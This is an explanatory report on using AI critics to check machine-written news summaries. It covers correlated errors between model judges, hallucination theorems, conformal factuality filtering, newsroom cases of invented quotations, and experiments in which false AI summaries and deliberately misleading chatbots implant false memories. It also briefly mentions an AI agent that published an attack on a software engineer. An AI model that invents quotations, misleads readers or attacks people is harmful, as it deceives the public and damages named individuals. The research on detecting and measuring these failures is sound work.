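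Part of the problem is that models are bad at correcting text they have just produced. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compares how models handle an error in their own output with how they handle the same error when it appears to come from someone else. The models had an average "blind spot" of 64.5% for their own errors. They could recognise these errors but did not start looking for them. Adding a word that signals a correction reduced the blind spot by 89%, and even "But" or "However" helped somewhat.

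Running the critic in a separate session should help with the blind spot, because the critic then receives the draft as outside text. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) recommends this, although it did not measure the blind spot directly. Lee and colleagues also used separate sessions, but a new session does not change what the model learned in training, so any false associations remain.

A model from a different company may not make independent errors either. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked randomly among the three wrong answers. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, but so did pairs of highly accurate models from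 different companies.

Kim and colleagues then used some of the models to grade the others. The graders gave weaker models inflated scores, because a grader marks a wrong answer as right if it would have made the same mistake. Similarly, designers who test a critic on errors made by old or unrelated summarisers may overestimate how many of its own model family's errors it will catch.

Newer models' errors are also strongly correlated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to pick the better of two responses and compared their choices with trusted labels. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they always err together. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent.

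A larger panel of critics provides less evidence than its size suggests when the critics' errors are correlated. Ten smaller judges in the same study had an average error correlation of 0.21. Hossain and colleagues estimate that the ten provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges, using the formula n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation. This estimate measures how much information the votes contain and does not predict how often the majority will be right.

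If these correlations also hold for errors in summaries, they can be used to estimate how much a second critic would help. Two critics that each miss 10% of faults would both miss only 1% if they were independent, but about 6% with a correlation of 0.56. Pairing a leading model with a small open one might work better, even though the small one is much weaker, because their mistakes overlap less. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between those groups. The small models were right just 66% of the time, but if the second critic missed 34% of faults, only about 4.4% would get past both critics at that correlation.

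A different kind of program may still make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with "decision models", another type of automatic judge. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even at higher effort settings. Possible causes include similar training and literal reading by all the judges, but the data could not separate them.

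### Faithful summaries that mislead

Even a critic that caught every unfaithful statement would not make every summary factual. The formula counts a draft as good if the source supports it, so it leaves out several ways a reader can end up believing something false.

A wrong or outdated article can fully support a false summary. A critic could search for newer or contradictory reports, but it would then need a way to choose between conflicting sources. A correct report may also not exist yet.

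A summary can also mislead by omission, as when it says that detectives questioned Ruth Amble but leaves out "as a witness". A designer could instruct the critic to reject misleading omissions as well as unsupported statements. That would help, but every summary leaves out most of the article. Whether an omission misleads depends on what readers will assume, and two careful human editors might disagree about that.

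Copied sentences can mislead once they lose their context, as in the summary about the clean-up on Mount Everest. A critic that checks sentences one at a time will accept all of them, so it has to also check how they connect.

Finally, the text may not contain enough information for anyone to judge whether a summary is correct. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. Nothing in the question or the answer reveals the mistake. A news page about "Mr MacIsaac" that gives no first name or home town creates the same difficulty, because neither the model nor the critic can do more than guess who he is.

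### What the impossibility theorems prove

Several mathematical papers contain sound results on whether language models must make things up. Most of these results concern a model working without a source text, so they support a weaker conclusion about news summaries than the papers' titles suggest.

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Kalai and Vempala consider a model trained on text with no errors in it. The text contains arbitrary facts, such as who ate a tuna sandwich at which restaurant last Tuesday. No general rule would let a model work out such a fact without having seen it. The model is also calibrated, which here means that the probabilities it gives to statements match how often they occur in real text. (A reader's calibrated trust is a separate matter.)

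New facts of this kind keep appearing in real text, so a calibrated model must sometimes generate statements that were not in its training text. It has no way to separate the true ones from the far more numerous false ones, so most of them will be false. Kalai and Vempala show that the rate of such falsehoods is at least the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training text, minus some correction terms. The number of facts that occur only once indicates how many others are missing from the training text. If half the facts about people's lunches appeared only once, about half of the model's statements about lunches would be false.

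The theorem assumes that false statements vastly outnumber true ones and that no single unseen fact is much more likely than the rest. *Innovation* (2026), which adds new lower bounds, points out that one version of the result becomes vacuous once the training text is too large relative to the number of unseen statements. More importantly for summaries, Kalai and Vempala write that there is "no clear statistical argument" that errors must occur when a model has a source document. If a program can check the output against the source, it can filter out the errors. They leave open whether anyone can build a program that does this perfectly.

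The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues covers more kinds of error. It links writing to a simpler task, judging whether a given statement is valid, which is tested on an equal mix of valid statements and errors. Apart from correction terms, a model's error rate in writing is at least twice its error rate on the test. If the training text never mentions someone's birthday, the model can only guess on the test and gets about half the items wrong, so nearly every birthday it generates for that person could be wrong.

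This analysis allows for a prompt, which can include an article, but the article usually supplies facts that the model would otherwise have to guess. When a summary contradicts its article, the error is more like another example in the paper, in which several models miscounted the letter D in "DEEPSEEK". The prompt contained the word, and a model that reasoned step by step counted correctly. Better models can therefore reduce this kind of error. When a summary adds a fact that the article does not contain, the error is more like the birthday example. If the hospital story does not give Amble's age and the model adds one, it is guessing.

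Kalai and colleagues also reject the claim that hallucination is inevitable for every system. The result applies to base models, which have had only their initial training on text. A program with a database of answers and a calculator could avoid hallucination by replying "I don't know" to everything else. They argue that models keep guessing partly because of how developers grade them. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so guessing could only raise a model's score. They propose that test instructions state a penalty for wrong answers. For example, if a model should answer only when it is more than 90% confident, it would lose nine points for a wrong answer and gain one for a right answer.

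Leaving a doubtful detail out of a summary is like answering "I don't know" to a question. If an editor model's training rewards full, specific summaries, it encourages the model to fill gaps instead. Adding a search engine does not remove this incentive, because when a search finds no clear answer, a guess still scores better than an omission under the usual grading.

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, ask whether a program can learn to detect false output. They treat the world as a set of true statements. A detector receives these statements one at a time and must eventually determine whether everything a language model can generate belongs to the set. They prove that, for most collections of possible worlds, no detector given only true examples can always succeed.

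The paper illustrates the setting with numbers. Suppose the true statements are the even numbers. A detector given only 2, 4, 6 and so on can never rule out that every whole number is true, because those examples would be true in that case too. It therefore cannot determine that 3 is false. If the examples also include errors labelled as such, the problem becomes solvable for every countable collection, because the detector eventually learns that 3 is false.

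Critics for news summaries are closer to this second, easier case. Developers can train them on summaries that people have marked as faulty, and the critics also have the article. But both results concern a detector that has to judge a model's entire output, with no article to consult and no time limit. Even the positive result shows only that the detector will be right after some finite but unspecified number of examples, so an operator can't rely on it when checking a particular summary.

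No theorem here rules out a perfect correction loop for summaries of a supplied article, but nobody knows how to build the critic it would need. Stroebl and colleagues contrast imperfect tests with proof checkers, which accept a mathematical proof only if every step follows formal rules. Ordinary language has no such rules for deciding whether "questioned in a fraud inquiry" fairly describes a witness interview.

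### Removing uncertain claims

A different approach does offer a mathematical guarantee, though it concerns an average. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, adapt conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past errors to set a safety margin for new cases. Their system deletes doubtful claims until the remaining text has a chosen probability of being entirely correct:

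1. The model's answer is split into separate claims, and each receives a confidence score. One scoring method generates five alternative answers and counts how many support the claim.
2. People check the claims in a set of example answers, known as the calibration set.
3. For each example, the system finds the lowest cut-off that removes every false claim.
4. It then picks a cut-off strict enough for the desired share of examples. With 49 examples and a target of 80%, it takes the 40th lowest of the 49 cut-offs.
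5. In new answers, it removes every claim that scores below this cut-off and joins the rest into a text.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested this on GPT-4, using 50 questions from each of three collections. When GPT-4 wrote short biographies from memory, fewer than a third were free of false claims. The method raised that share to about 80% but removed around half the claims. For questions that people had typed into Google, it raised the share of correct answers by about 15 percentage points but removed a quarter of the claims.

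In one example, several people shared the name John Estes. When asked about him, GPT-4 listed a blues musician, a politician, an American football player and a screenwriter, with several false details. The method kept only the musician and his dates. It might do less well on a confusion like MacIsaac's. If all five alternative answers draw on the same pages and merge the same two men, they will all contain the false claim, and it will receive a high score.

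The guarantee is that at least 80% of answers will be entirely correct on average over many answers, so the chance can be much lower for a particular answer. Suppose four-fifths of a service's summaries concern famous people, and 95% of those are correct. The rest concern little-known people, and only 20% of those are correct. The average is exactly 80%, so the service meets its target, but a reader looking up a local official would usually get a summary containing something false.

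The average also depends on the calibration set. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly chose different halves of their 50 examples for calibration, the results varied with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. A larger set would reduce this variation. New cases must also resemble the old ones, which is a harder problem for news. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) examines systems that retrieve documents before answering, and warns that differently worded questions or a change of model can break this condition. A sudden news event unlike any in the calibration set can also break it.

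An operator who wants higher average factual accuracy has to delete more claims. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes this trade-off for systems that search in several stages, where a stricter target can leave fewer claims or an empty answer. An empty answer contains no false claims but is of little use as a summary.

Deleting claims can itself create the kind of omission described above. "Detectives questioned Ruth Amble in a fraud inquiry" and "Detectives questioned Amble as a witness" could count as two claims. If the second scores just below the cut-off, the method removes it and keeps the first. The remaining text passes the mathematical test but is less fair to Amble than the original. News summaries would need a rule that keeps a qualification or denial together with the accusation it belongs to.

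### Reducing errors without a guarantee

Summaries are still worth checking before publication, even though the loop cannot remove every faulty one. In the first example, it removed 86% of the faulty summaries, which is a real benefit to people who would otherwise have been falsely accused of a crime. Human writers and checkers also make mistakes, so a rule that allowed only error-free methods would exclude them too. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled their test answers themselves because they had found extensive errors in earlier checks by paid crowd workers.

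Designers can also help the critic catch more errors by adding simple checks that do not depend on a language model, such as searching the source for the exact words of each quotation. Suppose a quarter of the faulty drafts in the example contain an altered quotation and no other error. Catching all of those drafts would lower the residual error rate from 2.8% to about 2.1%. Checking names against the source would catch invented people, but not false claims about people the source mentions.

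A second critic helps more if it makes different errors from the first. Suppose a loop sends a draft for rewriting whenever either critic rejects it. With the correlations that Hossain and colleagues measured, adding another leading model would reduce the residual error rate to about 1.7%, and adding the weaker but more independent one would reduce it to 1.4%. But the pair with the weaker model would wrongly reject about 40% of good drafts at each check, compared with 14% for two leading models, which means more computing and more delay.

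The most serious statements may need a different rule. Stroebl and colleagues found that when a wrong result is harmful enough, making no attempt can be better than trying repeatedly. Before sending an alert that police have arrested a named person, a system could check that the source contains that exact statement and, if it doesn't, show the publisher's own headline instead.

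## Newsroom records of editors checking machine-written summaries

Editors' corrections to machine-written summaries are hard to study because successful ones usually leave no public record. When an editor changes "charged" to "questioned" before publication, nobody outside the newsroom learns that the draft was wrong. Failures are easier to find because they leave correction notices, leaked test results and, in one case, an arbitrator's ruling. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), a running list of such failures in the British trade magazine Press Gazette, includes several of the cases below.

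No editor saw Apple's false alerts before they went out, but in most of the cases in this table, someone in the newsroom was responsible for checking the text or at least had the power to stop it.

| Outlet and date | Who was meant to check, and when | What got through | How long it stood | How the outlet corrected it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times, April 2026 | The reporter and then editors, before publication | An invented quotation from a party leader | 17 days | Real quotation and an editors' note |
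| Ars Technica, February 2026 | The reporter, before publication | Invented quotations from an engineer | 2 days | Retraction and apology |
| Sacramento Bee, April 2026 | The reporters of the original story, before publication | A sentence that mixed up several accusers | A short time, according to the owner | Sentence removed, no notice |
| Bloomberg, early 2025 | Journalists, before or after publication | At least three dozen faulty summaries | Less than a week for two about tariffs | Summaries removed or corrected, with notes on the articles |
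| Washington Post, December 2025 | A second language model, before release; people only in tests | Invented and misattributed quotations | Unknown | A promise of further improvements |
| Politico, 2024 | Nobody in practice, although a union contract required human oversight | Factual errors in live coverage and reports | Never corrected | Both tools eventually shut down |

### A summary of Pierre Poilievre's views printed as a quotation

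On 14 April 2026 the New York Times reported that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had secured a majority government. Some Conservative members of parliament had crossed to Carney's Liberals, and the article included an attack on them that it attributed to a March speech by the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre. "If these turncoats have any shred of integrity left," the quotation began, they should resign that night and stand in by-elections the next day. The quotation also appeared in print on page A7, according to Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre*.

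Poilievre had not said this. The reporter, Canada bureau chief Matina Stevis-Gridneff, had used an AI tool to find his latest public remarks. *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting* (Cyca, 2026) quotes the newspaper's explanation that the tool returned links to a video of a speech, along with what looked like quotations transcribed from it. Those quotations were the tool's own summary of Poilievre's comments. The Times would not say which tool it was.

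The corrected article quotes an April speech in which Poilievre said that when members of parliament switch parties, "constituents should be able to petition to throw them out". The invented version changed his position from proposing a new power for voters to demanding immediate resignations. It was not wildly out of character, since he also complained of "dirty backroom Liberal deals". The editors' note, which Willison (2026) reproduces, adds that he did not call the defectors turncoats in that speech.

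A reader called Iris noticed the problem within a day. On 15 April she replied to Stevis-Gridneff's post on the social network Bluesky, saying she had looked through Poilievre's March speeches and could not find the words. The Times corrected the article on 1 May. It blamed the delay on the reporter not using Bluesky regularly, so it seems nobody had seen the question.

According to the note, the reporter "should have checked the accuracy of what the A.I. tool returned", but the paper's policy also requires editors to review any use of generative AI. An editor reading the article would probably have seen an ordinary quotation from an experienced colleague, with nothing to suggest that software had supplied it. The link to a real video may have reassured the reporter too. Watching the speech would have exposed the error, as would searching a speech-recognition transcript of the video for "turncoats".

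### Ars Technica and the Sacramento Bee

Two months earlier, the technology site Ars Technica had made a similar mistake about someone much less famous, the software engineer Scott Shambaugh, who had written a blog post about an AI agent that published an attack on him. Benj Edwards, who covered AI for the site, wanted exact quotations from the post. By his account in Tobitt's list, an AI tool would not process the post because it described harassment, so he pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why. A paraphrase of Shambaugh's words ended up in his notes, and he put it in the article as a direct quotation without checking the blog.

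The article appeared on 13 February and came down two days later, according to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes*. Futurism's *Drawing Lines* reports that Shambaugh pointed out he had never said the words attributed to him. Ars Technica's *Editor’s Note* (2026) calls the quotations fabricated and the episode a "serious failure of our standards". The site dismissed Edwards and has since banned reporters from using AI to extract or summarise anything they then attribute to a named source, even as a paraphrase.

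McClatchy, the newspaper group that owns the Sacramento Bee, has a "content scaling agent" that rewrites its journalists' articles for different audiences. In April 2026 the Bee used it on a story about sexual assault allegations against Eric Swalwell, who has since resigned from Congress. One sentence confused the experiences of different women who had accused him, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Erroneous AI* (2026). People who knew the story first-hand missed the error. Such an error can attribute to the accused an act that nobody alleged in that form and make an accuser's account look inconsistent.

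The reporters on the original story reviewed the new version before publication, as company policy requires, but missed the mistake. After someone noticed it, the Bee removed the sentence without publishing a correction. Greg Farmer, McClatchy's head of local news, disputes that description, saying the journalists had "confirmed it was factual" and that an editor later found it unclear which of four anonymous witnesses had made a statement. Even by Farmer's account, readers of the first version could not know whose statement it was, and the Bee did not notify them of the change.

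### Bloomberg's removable summaries

Bloomberg, the financial news company, began putting AI summaries at the top of its articles in January 2025. It had corrected at least three dozen of them by the end of March, according to a New York Times report reproduced in *Bloomberg Has a Rocky Start With A.I. Summaries* (Price, 2025). The Washington Times (2025) found at least 20 articles whose summaries Bloomberg had taken down. One of these summaries falsely stated that the United Steelworkers, a trade union, opposed a mill owner's plans to sell steel mills. Bloomberg removed another, about President Trump's tariffs, because of an unspecified "inaccuracy".

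Bloomberg told the Times that journalists had "full control" over whether a summary appeared, before and after publication. But *Bloomberg and the Bots* (Darcy, 2025) reports that staff said they could not stop the software from publishing errors. Even if Bloomberg is right, a power to remove summaries is weaker than a requirement that somebody approve each one, because a journalist busy with the next story may not use that power.

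Bloomberg also said that 99% of its summaries met its editorial standards. In the same statement, which the technology writer Siegler quotes, the company said it publishes thousands of articles a day. Those figures are hard to reconcile with three dozen corrections. If Bloomberg summarised 1,000 articles a day, 1% would mean ten substandard summaries daily and several hundred by the end of March. Some may have had faults of style that needed no correction, or journalists may have removed them before anyone read them. Otherwise, most of the substandard summaries stayed up without a correction notice.

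### The Washington Post's rejected scripts

The Washington Post released "Your Personal Podcast", which turns its articles into audio briefings for each listener, even though testers had found errors before release. The testers read sample scripts and marked each one publishable or not. *'Iterate through'* (Tani, 2025), which is based on an internal review leaked to the news site Semafor, reports that between 68% and 84% of scripts failed in three rounds of testing.

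Those percentages don't measure how often the scripts contained false statements, because the Post told testers to fail a script if they were in doubt, and a script could presumably also fail for its tone. But the review concluded that more small changes to the prompts were "unlikely to meaningfully improve outcomes without introducing more risk". The product team still recommended a release, with a label warning of errors and a promise to keep working on the problems.

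In the released version of the Washington Post's AI podcasts, one language model turned an article into a script and a second checked the script for accuracy, the Post's head of product, Bailey Kattleman, told Chappell (2025, *Questions of accuracy arise as Washington Post uses AI to create personalized podcasts*). Digiday's *The Washington Post debuts AI-personalized podcasts to hook younger listeners* reports that the Post had also built a scoring program that covered factual accuracy and attribution. Within 48 hours of the launch, staff were reporting invented and misattributed quotations, and some episodes presented a source's opinion as the newspaper's own position (Tani, 2025, *Washington Post’s AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes*).

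It is unclear from the leaked figures whether the scripts that people rejected had already passed the second model. If they had, the tests would be a rare measurement of what an automatic critic misses in a working newsroom.

The Post defended the podcast as a test version and used an app notice to tell listeners to "verify information" against the original articles. Its staff union objected, noting that the paper corrects errors in its stories and asking why it should support technology "held to a different, lower standard". An ordinary correction is difficult because, as with Apple's alerts, each person may get a different text. The Post was still experimenting with the format in May 2026, according to Me, Myself, and AI's *Behind the AI in the Newsroom* (2026).

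### Politico's unedited tools

Politico, an American political news company, published machine-written text with no human check. Its "Live Summaries" of the 2024 Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate ran at the top of the home page. A second tool, Report-Builder, generated 500-word policy reports for paying subscribers that cited the work of Politico's journalists. The journalists' contract required human oversight of AI used in newsgathering and 60 days' notice of new tools that would materially affect their jobs. Their union filed grievances in August 2024.

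The arbitrator ruled for the union in November 2025. NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025) reports that he found factual errors in the summaries, which Politico never corrected, and "glaring errors" in the reports. He wrote that AI "as used in these instances" could not yet match human output for accuracy and reliability. NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools* reports that Politico later agreed to close Report-Builder and not to bring back the summaries.

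NewsGuild, the journalists' union, won the case and so had a strong reason to quote the most damaging findings. The arbitrator was deciding whether Politico broke a contract, so he did not need to measure how often the tools were wrong. His ruling is good evidence that unedited summaries contained errors and that nobody fixed them, but it does not show how many a human editor would have caught.

### Where checking seems to have worked

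The Post's testers are the clearest evidence that people can catch bad drafts. Their only job was to judge the scripts, and they could reject anything doubtful. The checking did not fail, but management did when it overruled them.

Other evidence of success is weaker. According to Tani, Business Insider had published fewer than a dozen AI-written stories overseen by human editors by December 2025, and one needed a minor correction. That is too few to give a useful correction rate. Editors at the Financial Times and the Independent's Bulletin service review AI summaries before publication (Digiday's *From fringe to frontline*). The Wall Street Journal puts three AI-written "Key Points" on articles, with a button that tells readers an editor checked them (Roush, 2025, *How the WSJ is using artificial intelligence*).

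It is mildly encouraging that Tobitt's entries for the Financial Times and the Journal in August 2026 concern opinion columns that outside contributors wrote with AI, not these summaries. A short summary of a finished article is also relatively easy to check, because the article is on the same page and takes only a few minutes to read.

### Why people missed the errors

The best-documented cause is that people relied on a summary without checking the source. The Times gave this as the reporter's mistake in its note, and Edwards gave the same explanation for his. Peter Vandermeersch, a former chief executive of the newspaper publisher Mediahuis Ireland, also gave this explanation. He used ChatGPT, Perplexity and Gemini to summarise reports for his blog, worked from the summaries, "trusting they were accurate", and published invented quotations. All three people could have opened the original,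 whether a video, a blog post or a report.

Checking a summary against its source, such as the transcript of a three-hour meeting, takes up much of the time the software saves. Columbia Journalism Review's *I Tested How Well AI Tools Work for Journalism* reports that people took three to four hours to summarise meeting transcripts, while AI tools took about a minute. It recommends using the tools for short summaries, always verifying the facts, and never publishing long summaries.

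The volume of machine-written text makes thorough checking even harder. In CapRadio's *The Sacramento Bee's use of AI leads to protest amongst reporters* (2026), the union's vice chair says McClatchy designed its tool to increase how much the Bee publishes. More than 30 of the paper's 40 journalists have refused to put their names on the tool's output. McClatchy says the tool saves time for original reporting, but it also gives reporters extra versions of their own stories to check for mistakes they would not have made themselves.

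One journalist at the business magazine Fortune has written more than 600 AI-assisted stories, including seven in one day. He goes back to the original documents and asks companies for comment, but admits he is less thorough than a magazine fact-checker. Slashdot's *Will 'AI-Assisted' Journalists Bring Errors and Retractions?* quotes these details from the Wall Street Journal. They show how little time each story can get, but not whether his stories contain more errors than other journalists' stories.

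The evidence for time pressure in the individual failures is mostly circumstantial. Cyca thinks the wording of the Times's note suggests haste, and the article covered a major political event. Edwards said he was working while ill. Neither newsroom has published a timeline of who read its article and for how long.

Editors also have few cues for spotting machine-written errors. A tired reporter's draft may contain a gap, a query or a garbled sentence where the facts are uncertain, but an invented quotation is as fluent as a real one. At the Danish newspaper Berlingske, a journalist asked an AI tool to summarise expert quotations from an earlier article but never gave it the article. The tool invented quotations, and the paper published them. The paper later removed seven paragraphs and corrected two other quotations.

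The Bee's reporters knew the story well, but they may have checked the new version against memory instead of their notes. Every part of the faulty sentence apparently came from real reporting, so it would have sounded familiar. Memory may also be unreliable, since one experiment suggests that reading a faulty summary can change what a checker remembers.

The Times, Ars Technica, Berlingske and McClatchy all had policies that should have prevented the errors. So did Politiken, another Danish paper, which published an AI-written fact box with false claims about an author's prizes and books. Politiken said its procedures "always require human control and approval", but nobody had carried out the check properly. A rule like that would be more effective if the publishing software blocked an article until somebody had checked each quotation against its source.

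### What correction notices leave out

A correction is strong evidence that an error happened, because an outlet has little reason to admit to one it did not make. The best notices also explain the cause, as the Times's did, but Bloomberg referred to an "inaccuracy" without saying what was inaccurate. The Bee and Politico published no notices for their errors, so a count of corrections alone would miss both cases.

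Errors that nobody notices usually leave no record. Vandermeersch's blog gives a rare idea of how many there might be. By late 2025 he had realised that two of his posts contained AI-generated quotations, and had not corrected them. A journalist at the Dutch newspaper NRC then checked all 53 posts and found that 15 contained quotations he could not verify, more than seven times as many posts as Vandermeersch had noticed. This was one man's blog, so these figures should not be applied to newspapers with editors.

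The number of accurate summaries is also missing, as it was for Apple's alerts. A low reported correction rate can mean that the summaries were good, that few people compared them with the articles, or that the outlet corrects mistakes without disclosing them.

These records also cannot show how often human editors miss errors. Newsrooms could measure this by keeping each machine draft alongside the published version and having a second person check a random sample of both against the source. The Post's tests came closest, but they measured errors only in the drafts.

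## Experiments on what a false or corrected summary does to readers

A false summary can change what people remember, even if they saw the event or had already read an accurate account of it. A false claim can keep influencing people after they learn it is false, which limits what a published correction can achieve. Most of the evidence comes from experiments using crash videos, police reports and health topics, so it applies only indirectly to news about named people.

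### The misinformation effect

The misinformation effect occurs when false information received after an event changes a person's memory of it. In 1974 the psychologists Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed people films of car accidents and asked how fast the cars had been going. People gave higher estimates if the question used "smashed" than if it used "hit". A week later, those who had heard "smashed" were more likely to report seeing broken glass, although the film showed none.

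SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) describes this work and a larger set of experiments from 1978, in which Loftus, David Miller and Helen Burns tested 1,242 people. Participants watched slides of an accident between a car and a pedestrian. Some then received false information and did worse on later tests of what they had seen. For example, they might be told of a yield sign when the slides had shown a stop sign. False information lowered their scores more when it came just before the test than when it came straight after the slides, perhaps because their memory of the slides had faded by then.

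### Crash videos and a wrong road sign

*AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (Sim, Eiger and Kohno, 2026) adapted the 1978 design to AI summaries. It used two almost identical 25-second animated clips in which a red car turns at a junction and hits a pedestrian. One clip showed a stop sign and the other a yield sign.

Before testing participants' memory, the researchers examined how well AI models could summarise the clips. They asked ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite for five summaries of each clip, 20 in all. The prompt asked for a factual, neutral account of at least 300 words, without speculation.

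| Fault | Share of the 20 summaries |
|---|---|
| At least one mistake | 100% |
| No mention of the collision | 95% |
| Non-critical inaccuracy | 90% |
| Critical inaccuracy | 65% |
| Invented material | 60% |

One summary stated that the pedestrian did not enter the road. Only one of the 20 mentioned the collision, so at least nine of Gemini's ten left it out. The same Gemini model had the lowest error rate in Vectara's ranking of text summaries, so a model that is fairly reliable with text can still fail badly with video. Twenty summaries of two animated clips are too few to give a general error rate, and news summarisers mostly work from text.

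In the memory experiment, participants watched one of the clips and came back 24 to 48 hours later to read either an accurate summary of it or one with the wrong road sign. Sim and colleagues created the false versions by cutting sentences from AI summaries and inserting AI-written text with the wrong details. They told some participants that an AI model had written the summary, and others that a person had. Everyone then answered 12 two-choice questions about the video, including whether the car had approached a stop sign or a yield sign.

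Among the 328 people who passed the attention checks, 83.6% of those who had read an accurate summary chose the right sign, compared with 44.8% of those who had read a false one. Of all participants, 96.6% still knew whether the scene took place by day or by night, so they had not forgotten the whole video. According to Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026), people accepted the false detail just as often when the text was labelled as AI-written, and low trust in AI did not protect them.

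The effect is large, but the gap of 39 percentage points probably overstates the harm done by the false summary alone. Everyone read either a false or an accurate summary, and those who read the accurate one had just seen the right answer. Some of them may have forgotten the sign and relearned it from the text. People who read no summary would probably have scored in between.

If about half the participants read a false summary, the gap between 44.8% and 50% could easily be chance, although SmarterArticles describes the score as worse than a coin toss. A score near 50% might mean that the summary convinced about half of its readers, or that many of them no longer knew the answer and guessed. The experiment also tested an error that the researchers had planted, so it does not show whether leaving out the collision, the models' most common serious error, would make anyone forget that it happened.

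These results suggest that it is risky to check a summary from memory, as the Sacramento Bee's reporters may have done. A reporter who attended a court hearing could read a fluent but false account of it and afterwards remember the hearing that way. Sim and colleagues question the common assumption that a "human in the loop", a person who reviews what the AI writes, will correct its mistakes. However, their participants could not watch the video again and were not told to look for errors, so an editor with the source open is better placed to catch them.

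### Looking for errors in a police report

Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, tested whether such precautions help. They gave 432 people an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident. A day later, participants read an AI-generated police report about the incident that was either accurate or contained false information. They then took memory tests and rated their perceptions of the incident.

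The false information impaired participants' memory of the incident and changed how they saw it. The effect was stronger in those who identified strongly with the police. This is more relevant to a falsely accused person than a mistake about a road sign, because it suggests that an error in a report can alter readers' judgement as well as their recall.

The researchers tried two safeguards: having participants actively look for errors in the report, and showing them police body-camera footage. The published abstract describes the safeguards as "largely effective". The conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026), refers more cautiously to "partial protection". Both phrases imply that the error still had some influence, but neither abstract gives a figure for how much remained after each safeguard.

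Earlier research on cameras also found a partial benefit. In *Law and (rec)order*, eleven police officers wrote statements after a use-of-force exercise, then revised them after watching their own camera footage. They removed some of their errors but not all. Eleven officers are too few to measure the benefit precisely. Fradella and White (2026) point out in *AI is writing police reports* that AI-written reports in working police departments can also contain errors after officers have reviewed them.

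Newsrooms could ask a human editor to find the mistakes in a summary, which is harder than approving it, and require the editor to open the source. Someone glancing at a phone alert is unlikely to look for mistakes or open the source.

### False summaries of articles

*Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to news summaries. Each of the 180 participants read an article about elections in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting in Britain, then did a short unrelated task. One group did nothing further before the test. Two groups read an AI summary of the article, either honest or misleading, and two discussed the article with an honest or misleading chatbot. All participants then answered 15 questions about whether particular points, five of them false, had appeared in the original article.

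The misleading chatbot produced the most false memories. The abstract states that the misleading summary also increased them, but Hedrih (2026), in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, reports that this increase was slight and could have been chance. Each group had only 36 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. It does not support assuming that a false news summary would distort memory as much as the false crash summaries did.

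The difference may be partly because these participants had just read the article, whereas the others had watched the video at least a day earlier. The 1978 experiments also found that false information did less damage when it came soon after the event.

A chatbot may do more harm than a fixed text because it responds to what the reader believes. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024) gives an example from simulated witness interviews about a robbery. The robbers had arrived on foot, but a chatbot confirmed a participant's false memory that they had come by car, then repeated it and explained why it mattered. Explanations can also make false news more convincing. *Deceptive explanations by large language models lead people to change their beliefs* (2025) reports an experiment with 589 people in which an AI system's deceptive explanations increased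 belief in false headlines more than a wrong verdict without an explanation did.

The misleading chatbots in these experiments were deliberately set up that way, so an ordinary one would probably do less damage. If someone asked it about a false alert, it might even correct the mistake, but it could also repeat the claim with extra details that make it sound better supported.

### Learning from accurate summaries

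Accurate AI summaries can help people learn. In *Generating the Past*, Karell, Shu and colleagues (2025) gave 193 people a text of about 500 words on the Seattle General Strike of 1919. Those who read a summary by GPT-4o answered more factual questions correctly than those who read a blog post by experts. A second experiment, with about 1,900 people, added a student protest movement from the late 1960s and compared AI summaries with Wikipedia articles of similar length. Readers of the AI summaries again did better.

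In both experiments, readers of the AI summary scored 0.48 standard deviations higher than readers of the human text. With a difference of that size, a randomly chosen reader of the AI summary would outscore a randomly chosen reader of the human text about 63% of the time, ignoring ties. Knowing that AI had written the text made no significant difference. Readers of politically slanted AI summaries also scored higher on factual recall than readers of Wikipedia.

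The first experiment gave the AI an advantage because its prompt included the test questions and answers. The second was fairer because every version of the text contained the information needed to answer the questions. Karell and colleagues suspect that the AI summaries were simply easier to read, and the summaries' sentences did tend to be shorter than Wikipedia's.

By contrast, Digital Watch's *Study finds AI summaries can flatten understanding compared with reading sources* describes seven experiments in which people who learned about a topic from chatbot digests were faster than those who used ordinary web search, but understood it less deeply and could give fewer specific details about it. The experiments, by a team at the Wharton business school and New Mexico State University, had more than 10,000 participants.

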